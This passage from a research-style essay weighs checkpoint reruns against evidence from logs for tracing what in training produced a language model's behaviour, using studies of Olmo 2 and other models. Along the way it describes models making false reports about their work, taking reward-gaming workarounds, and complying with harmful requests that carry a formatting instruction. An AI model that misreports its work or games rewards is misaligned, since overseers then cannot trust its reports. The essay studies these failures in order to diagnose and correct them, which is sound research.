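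These findings narrow the search for how the model acquired the tendency, though they don't explain it. If the model had been misreading instructions, the developers would look for fine-tuning examples with confusing instructions. Since it seems to avoid long jobs, they should look for rewards that gave a workaround the same score as a proper fix, or that penalized long answers. They could also repeat the blocked task on each saved checkpoint, once with a few errors and once with many. The first checkpoint where the number of errors affects whether the model uses a workaround would be a much better clue to the source than one where workarounds just become more common, because a model can use workarounds for other reasons.

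## Whether retraining from a checkpoint can replace the tests

Nobody can rerun the summer of 1914 without the assassination in Sarajevo, but developers can rerun part of a model's training. If they suspect that a reward caused their model to make false reports, they can return to a checkpoint saved before they used that reward, train again without it, and see whether the false reports come back. So it is fair to ask why they should spend weeks judging how likely each clue was.

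### The case for rerunning

Retraining from a checkpoint with the suspected cause removed comes close to showing what would have happened without it. Historians cannot observe this counterfactual because of Holland's fundamental problem of causal inference. The original run and the rerun start from the same weights and can otherwise use the same data, settings and software, so the removed cause is the only planned difference between them.

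With a rerun, investigators don't have to estimate how often engineers misdate their notes or list every rival explanation. If the false reports reliably disappear without the reward, the reward was necessary for them in that run, though other things may have been necessary too. In our invented investigation, even before anyone remembered the earlier environment, a rerun without the new reward would probably have shown the false reports rising anyway. Reruns also let investigators measure the size of an effect, which clues from inside a case seldom do.

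Leon Bergen, a researcher at Goodfire, told Ai2 that outsiders can reproduce every stage of its Olmo models' training, so his team could change one component and measure the result instead of guessing which component mattered.

### Harmful answers in Olmo 2

Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, used reruns to explain a harmful behaviour in Olmo 2 7B, an Ai2 model with about seven billion weights. The model refuses most harmful requests, but it sometimes complies if the user adds a harmless instruction about format. Goodfire's web version of the study gives the example of a request for a message spreading false information about a competitor. The model always refused the request on its own, but it complied in 95 per cent of attempts when the request included "no more than 50 words".

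The average was much lower. The researchers took 120 requests of this kind from real conversations, sampled 100 answers to each, and had another AI model judge them. After they reran preference training on the original data, 7.63 per cent of the answers were harmful. A human checked 500 of the judge's verdicts and agreed with 90.6 per cent.

Ai2 had released one checkpoint from just before preference training and one from just after. The earlier model almost never complied, so the habit appeared during preference training. That stage used 378,341 pairs of answers written by 20 AI models. GPT-4o had graded the answers, and the highest-graded one became the preferred answer in each pair.

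To find the pairs responsible, Xiao and Aranguri used the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. For each of 150 requests, they ran a harmful answer and a refusal through the earlier checkpoint and subtracted the refusal's average activations from the harmful answer's. They averaged these differences to get a direction that represented the change in behavior. They also calculated a direction for each training pair by subtracting the rejected answer's activations from the preferred answer's, and ranked the pairs by how close their directions were to the behavior change. Many of the top-ranked pairs were harmful requests where the preferred answer complied and the rejected one refused, so they look mislabeled.

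Similarity is only a clue, so the researchers tested it by repeating preference training from the earlier checkpoint about forty times. In some reruns they removed the highest-ranked pairs, and in others they swapped the labels so that the rejected answer became the preferred one. They compared their ranking with random choice and two other methods. One uses gradients, which show how each pair would change the model's weights, and the other has an AI judge rate how toxic each answer is. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers after each rerun, compared with 7.63% for the original data.

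| Ranking method | Remove 3,000 | Remove 12,000 | Remove 30,000 | Swap 3,000 | Swap 12,000 | Swap 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 | 7.68 | 5.16 | 4.96 |
| Similarity | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 | 6.38 | 6.33 | 1.66 |
| Gradients | 3.75 | 3.10 | 5.78 | 6.71 | 2.57 | 2.51 |
| AI judge | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.61 | 6.89 | 4.63 | 3.73 |

Removing the 30,000 most similar pairs, about 8 per cent of the data, cut harmful answers by 63 per cent. Swapping those pairs' labels instead cut harmful answers by 78 per cent. Removing 30,000 random pairs cut them by only 13 per cent, so the choice of pairs mattered. The gradient method and the AI judge both did better than similarity when the researchers removed only 3,000 pairs. But ranking all the pairs by similarity cost about $30 in computing, compared with $320 for the gradient method and $500 for the AI judge, not including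 retraining.

The researchers also dropped every pair that contained an answer from any of four source models, which they chose with a variant of the similarity method. Goodfire reports that this cut the harmful answers by 84 per cent. Those four models had written 92,622 of the preferred answers, about a quarter of the total, and the removal also covered pairs where they had written the rejected answer. The largest random removal was 30,000 pairs, so we can't tell how much of the 84 per cent came from having less preference data. The model's mathematics score did not fall, which suggests that the rest of the preference training still worked.

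### Why the percentages are not shares of blame

The three reductions add up to 225 per cent, and two of them come from the same 30,000 pairs. Swapping the labels removes a push towards harmful answers and adds a push towards refusing. It can also disrupt training in general. Swapping 30,000 random pairs cut harmful answers by 35 per cent and lowered the mathematics score, although nobody had reason to blame those pairs. Measured against that control, swapping the chosen pairs reduced harmful answers by 67 per cent rather than 78.

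Different causes can also have effects that add up to more than 100 per cent. The 84 per cent reduction came from removing the pairs of four source models. Removing the pairs of four other models, picked out by the AI judge's ranking, still cut the harmful answers by 60 per cent. Part of the overlap arises because some pairs set a model from one group against a model from the other, so both removals included them. But causes that only work together would also give a total above 100 per cent. Maria would have lost the job without her certificate and also without her experience, so removing either one reduces her success by 100 per cent.

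The effect of removing data may not be proportional to the amount removed either. Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. Fine-tuning on the mixture made a model give misaligned answers to unrelated questions 18.7 per cent of the time. Removing a random half of the mixture took out about half the financial advice, but the rate fell only to 13.9 per cent, a reduction of about a quarter. Removing all the financial advice brought it to zero. If we treated these reductions as shares of blame, the half removed first would get about a quarter and the other half about three quarters, although the split was random.

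A figure like 63 per cent still helps someone decide what to fix, because it estimates how much one change would reduce the behavior if everything else stayed the same.

### Estimating a stage's effect without retraining

Developers may want to know how much a whole stage of training contributed without paying to repeat the rest. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, define the effect of a stage S on the model's response to an input x as

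γ(x, θ) − γ(x, θ₋S).

Here θ is the model's final weights, and θ₋S is the weights it would have had without the updates in stage S but with the later ones. The function γ measures the behavior, for example by the log probability the model gives a particular answer. We can measure the first term directly. The second is a counterfactual, which Zhang and colleagues estimate by calculating how a small change in the weights would have carried through the rest of training.

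For example, suppose one update raised a single weight by 1, and each later update closes a tenth of the remaining gap between the actual run and a run that skipped that update. After ten more updates, the gap is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. We multiply this by how strongly the behavior responds to the weight to get the update's effect. The full method does the same for all the weights at once, then adds up the effects of every update in the stage.

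The "tenth" is the weak point, because Zhang and colleagues calculate how fast gaps shrink or grow along the path the run actually took, and the counterfactual run might have taken a very different path. They prove an upper bound on the resulting error. This bound grows with the square of the size of the skipped updates and exponentially with the number of updates since the stage began, so the method is most trustworthy for short, late stages and least trustworthy for pretraining. The method also requires a record of the weights and settings throughout the run, not just occasional checkpoints, and it assumes a simpler update rule than developers normally use for large language models.

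Zhang and colleagues compared their estimates with the results of real retraining. The correlation was about 0.95 for small networks that recognize handwritten digits. For a model that classifies photographs of faces, it was 0.55 for the first of three stages, 0.70 for the second and 0.84 for the third. For Gemma 3, a language model they trained to detect toxic comments, it ranged from 0.86 to 0.98. When they measured how much computing the method needs, their largest model had 410 million weights, but they trained only 788,000 weights added to it, and the stage they estimated lasted 20 updates. They say it is still an open question whether the method works for large models.

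A high correlation shows that the method can identify which inputs a stage affected most, but the estimated effects may still be too large or too small.

Skipping a whole stage may also be the wrong counterfactual. A model without pretraining can hardly produce a sentence, so almost every behavior depends on pretraining, and learning this doesn't help anyone find a flawed dataset. King, Keohane and Verba defined the effect of incumbency by comparing a Democratic incumbent with another Democratic nominee, rather than with no Democrat on the ballot. Similarly, developers who want to know what a flawed reward did should usually compare it with a corrected reward rather than no reward.

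### How much an unchanged rerun can vary

Even if the developers change nothing, a second run may not match the first. Software uses a random seed, a starting number for its random choices, to decide things like the order of the training data. The arrangement of the machines can also change that order or how calculations are rounded.

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes five models fine-tuned on the same data with the same settings but different random seeds. In the most extreme case, their harmfulness scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variation between runs was roughly twice the error that researchers usually report, which accounts only for the uncertainty from using a limited number of test questions. A developer who retrained one such model without a suspected dataset and saw its score fall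 from 0.82 to 0.73 might therefore have measured only the effect of changing the seed.

The error margins in the Olmo 2 study have the same limitation, because they reflect differences between prompts rather than between training runs. The random removals and the unchanged rerun give a rough idea of the variation between runs, with results ranging from 6.67 to 8.18 per cent. A fall to 2.86 per cent is far outside this range, but the difference between 3.48 and 3.75 per cent is too small to show which ranking method is better.

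It is harder to explain why, with the gradient method, removing 12,000 pairs reduced the harmful answers to 3.10 per cent, but removing those pairs and 18,000 more left them at 5.78 per cent. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that the gradient method becomes noisier further down the list. But if the extra 18,000 pairs were close to a random choice, removing them should have made little difference. They may have included many pairs that had taught the model to refuse, or retraining may vary more than it appeared to in the random removals. Repeating both runs with several new seeds would help distinguish these explanations.

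Developers therefore need to compare a changed rerun with unchanged ones. An exact replay with the original seed isn't enough, because removing pairs changes which examples the model sees together, which alters the run whatever the pairs contain. Suppose the developers run four copies with the suspected cause and four without it, all with fresh random seeds. If the cause makes no difference, the chance that the four runs without it will have the four lowest rates is 1 in 70, the same as the chance of sorting Muriel Bristol's eight cups of tea correctly by guessing.

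*Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) uses this kind of design. The researchers changed the training data of GPT-2, a model with 124 million weights, to strengthen or weaken its preference for a certain sentence pattern, and trained each version with five seeds. The preference rose by 0.66 to 0.84 with the strengthened data, and changed by between −0.02 and 0.06 with the control data. These ranges are too far apart for the seed to plausibly explain the difference. But GPT-2 is small by current standards, and *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that researchers rarely compare several seeds for large models because of the expense.

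If the developers can do only one changed rerun, they should treat the result as a clue and calculate its likelihood ratio. Suppose the behavior appears in 95 per cent of unchanged reruns and, if the suspected cause matters, never appears without it. A changed rerun without the behavior is then 1/0.05, or 20, times as likely if the cause matters as if it doesn't. If the behavior appears in only 20 per cent of unchanged reruns, the ratio is 1/0.8, or 1.25, and the rerun is only a straw-in-the-wind test. Developers may well face the second situation, because they tend to investigate behaviors that surprised them, and some of those will have been flukes of one run.

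### Two causes, either of which would have been enough

Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. If we repeat the scene twice, leaving out Suzy the first time and Billy the second, the bottle breaks both times. Someone who relied on these two reruns would conclude that neither throw mattered.

The same thing could happen to the developers investigating false reports. If the earlier environment and the new reward shared a flaw, each might have been enough to make false reports common. Removing either one would then change little, and only a rerun without both would reveal their effect. The number of reruns grows quickly with the number of suspected causes. Six causes can be present or absent in 64 combinations, so running each combination with four seeds would take 256 reruns. The method that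 Zhang and colleagues propose doesn't avoid the difficulty, because it adds up the separate effects of individual updates, which can all be close to zero when each update has a substitute.

Rosser and Lee may have found this kind of redundancy in practice. They fine-tuned a partly trained version of Olmo 3 7B on about 25,000 examples and studied seven behaviors that became more common, such as using bold type and telling upset users that their feelings are valid. They ranked the examples with several methods, removed the top 10 or 25 per cent, and trained again. For most behaviors, this worked no better than removing examples at random.

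Fewer than 0.2 per cent of the examples contained wording like "your feelings are valid", but removing the 10 per cent of examples that seemed most responsible for it did not make the model use such wording less often. Deleting every bold marking from the data did not reduce the share of answers with bold type. Training on coding problems alone still produced most of the behaviors.

Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned to imitate an AI assistant, including most of these habits, before fine-tuning began. Almost any set of assistant conversations would then bring the habits out, so no particular set would be necessary. Alternatively, every example may contribute a little. Poor ranking is a less likely explanation, because the same methods worked when the researchers knew the cause. In the test with risky financial advice, the AI judge found 97 per cent of the harmful examples,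 and removing the examples it chose reduced the misaligned answers to zero.

Refusing harmful requests was the clear exception, since removing the top-ranked examples did reduce refusals. The researchers then added the top-ranked quarter of the examples to the coding problems, and the refusals returned. Removing a cause tests whether it was necessary for the behavior, while adding it to a run that lacks it tests whether it is sufficient in that setting. Adding causes one at a time would therefore reveal both Suzy and Billy, but not whose rock broke the bottle.

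These results also limit what we can conclude from the Olmo 2 study. It examined a failure to refuse, the only kind of behavior that Rosser and Lee could reliably change by removing data. Reruns might be much less informative about flattery or a fondness for goblins. In Olmo's later preference data, Goodfire identified the examples behind invented web links and excessive praise for nonsensical physics, but its changes to the data or the training only partly reduced either behavior.

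### What happened in the original run

Developers can rerun training to learn what would happen if they trained again, but they still need the original log to find out what happened the first time. If the earlier environment and the new reward were each sufficient to cause false reports, removing only one of them and retraining would give the same final result. The outputs sampled during the original run can show that false reports were already common before anyone used the new reward, just as seeing Suzy's rock arrive first shows that it was the one that broke the bottle.

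The developers can also learn more from a rerun if they read its log instead of checking only the final model. Without the earlier environment, the false reports might still appear, but thousands of steps later, after the new reward comes into use. The delay would be evidence that the earlier environment started them in the original run, just as Wang would use the timing of a law as evidence of the motive behind it.

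Reinforcement learning makes the original path especially hard to recover, because a new seed gives the model different answers to learn from. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) planted a behavior in a small model and tested methods for finding the answers that had taught it. After he controlled for how fluent the text was, the results changed from seed to seed. Ranking training steps by gradient size, without considering the behavior, matched or beat the best targeted method on two of three seeds. The targeted methods may be unreliable, or each run may have learned from different answers. In either case, a rerun can't identify the answers that taught the original model.

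The developers also have to decide what else should change in a rerun. If they remove a reward, they should let the model generate new answers instead of reusing those in the old log, because the reward shaped the old answers. King, Keohane and Verba's replacement candidate does not get the incumbent's name recognition for the same reason. It's harder to decide how to treat the staff's choices. Suppose engineers noticed the false reports halfway through the original run and added a penalty for them. They might not have added it without the suspected cause. Keeping the penalty in the rerun could hide a second cause, but dropping it means guessing what the engineers would have done. The developers can try both versions, but only if somebody recorded why the penalty was added.

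### Choosing which rerun to pay for

Even the Olmo 2 study, which repeated only one stage for a fairly small model, covered a single behavior because each change to the data required repeating all of preference training. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, observe that the more accurate methods of linking a model's behavior to its training data can require training thousands of models, which is impractical for large ones. Estimating each example's influence after training takes less computation. According to *Traceprop* (2026), it still requires one or two extra passes over the training data, which often take more computation than the fine-tuning itself. *Traceprop* proposes recording the necessary information during training, when the software already calculates most of it.

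Developers can save money by rerunning a smaller model, but the results may not carry over to a larger one. The 32-billion-weight Olmo 2 model complied with about 25 per cent of the harmful requests that came with a formatting instruction, roughly three times the rate of the smaller model. A removal that cuts the behavior by 63 per cent in one model might do much more or much less in the other. Rosser and Lee saved money by using about 1 per cent of the fine-tuning data and training a small set of added weights. Their version gave usable answers 49 per cent of the time, against 98 per cent for the published model, so some of their failures to remove a behavior may not occur with full training.

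Clues make reruns practical by showing where to start and what to remove. In the Olmo 2 study, nobody had to repeat pretraining because the two checkpoints had been released, and the similarity ranking picked out 8 per cent of the pairs to remove. Without a ranking, the researchers would have had to remove pairs at random, which achieved very little.

In our invented investigation, the earlier environment was the most probable explanation after three clues. We could test it by repeating the whole of reinforcement learning without that environment, but a rerun with the original setup that stops just before the new reward comes into use would take less compute. The false reports should already be common by then if the earlier environment was responsible, but not if the new reward was responsible and somebody recorded the wrong date.

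| | New reward | Earlier environment | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before the rerun | 0.29 | 0.68 | 0.03 |
| Probability that false reports appear | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| **If they appear** | **0.02** | **0.96** | **0.01** |
| **If they don't** | **0.76** | **0.19** | **0.06** |

The developers could use either result to decide which cause to remove next. They thought of this rerun only because a clue made them wonder about timing, and they had to estimate probabilities to see that it was worth doing. If the false reports appear, they should next run the same short stretch without the earlier environment, using several seeds. They should save the full-length reruns for checking whether the new reward would have caused the same habit by itself.

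### An experiment with equal budgets

An experiment could help settle whether developers should rely mainly on reruns or on clues. Engineers would train a set of models, planting the causes of certain behaviors. Some behaviors would have one cause, some would need two causes together, and some would have two causes that were each enough on its own. In the last group, the engineers would introduce the second cause only after the first had made the behavior common, so they would know which had acted first.

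Teams of investigators would then get equal budgets covering computing and their own time. One team would have the logs and checkpoints but could not rerun training. Another could rerun training from any checkpoint but would not see the original logs. A third would have the logs and could also rerun training. For every model, each team would say which change would have prevented the behavior and what produced it in the original run.

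We expect reruns to do better on the question about prevention, and logs to do better on the question about the original run when two causes were each sufficient. If the team with reruns alone matched the combined team on both questions, weighing clues would be second best even for explaining the past. If the team with logs alone came close to the others on prevention, many expensive reruns would be unnecessary. The engineers should repeat the experiment with models of several sizes, because reruns may do much better than logs when each rerun costs $50 and worse when the budget covers only one.
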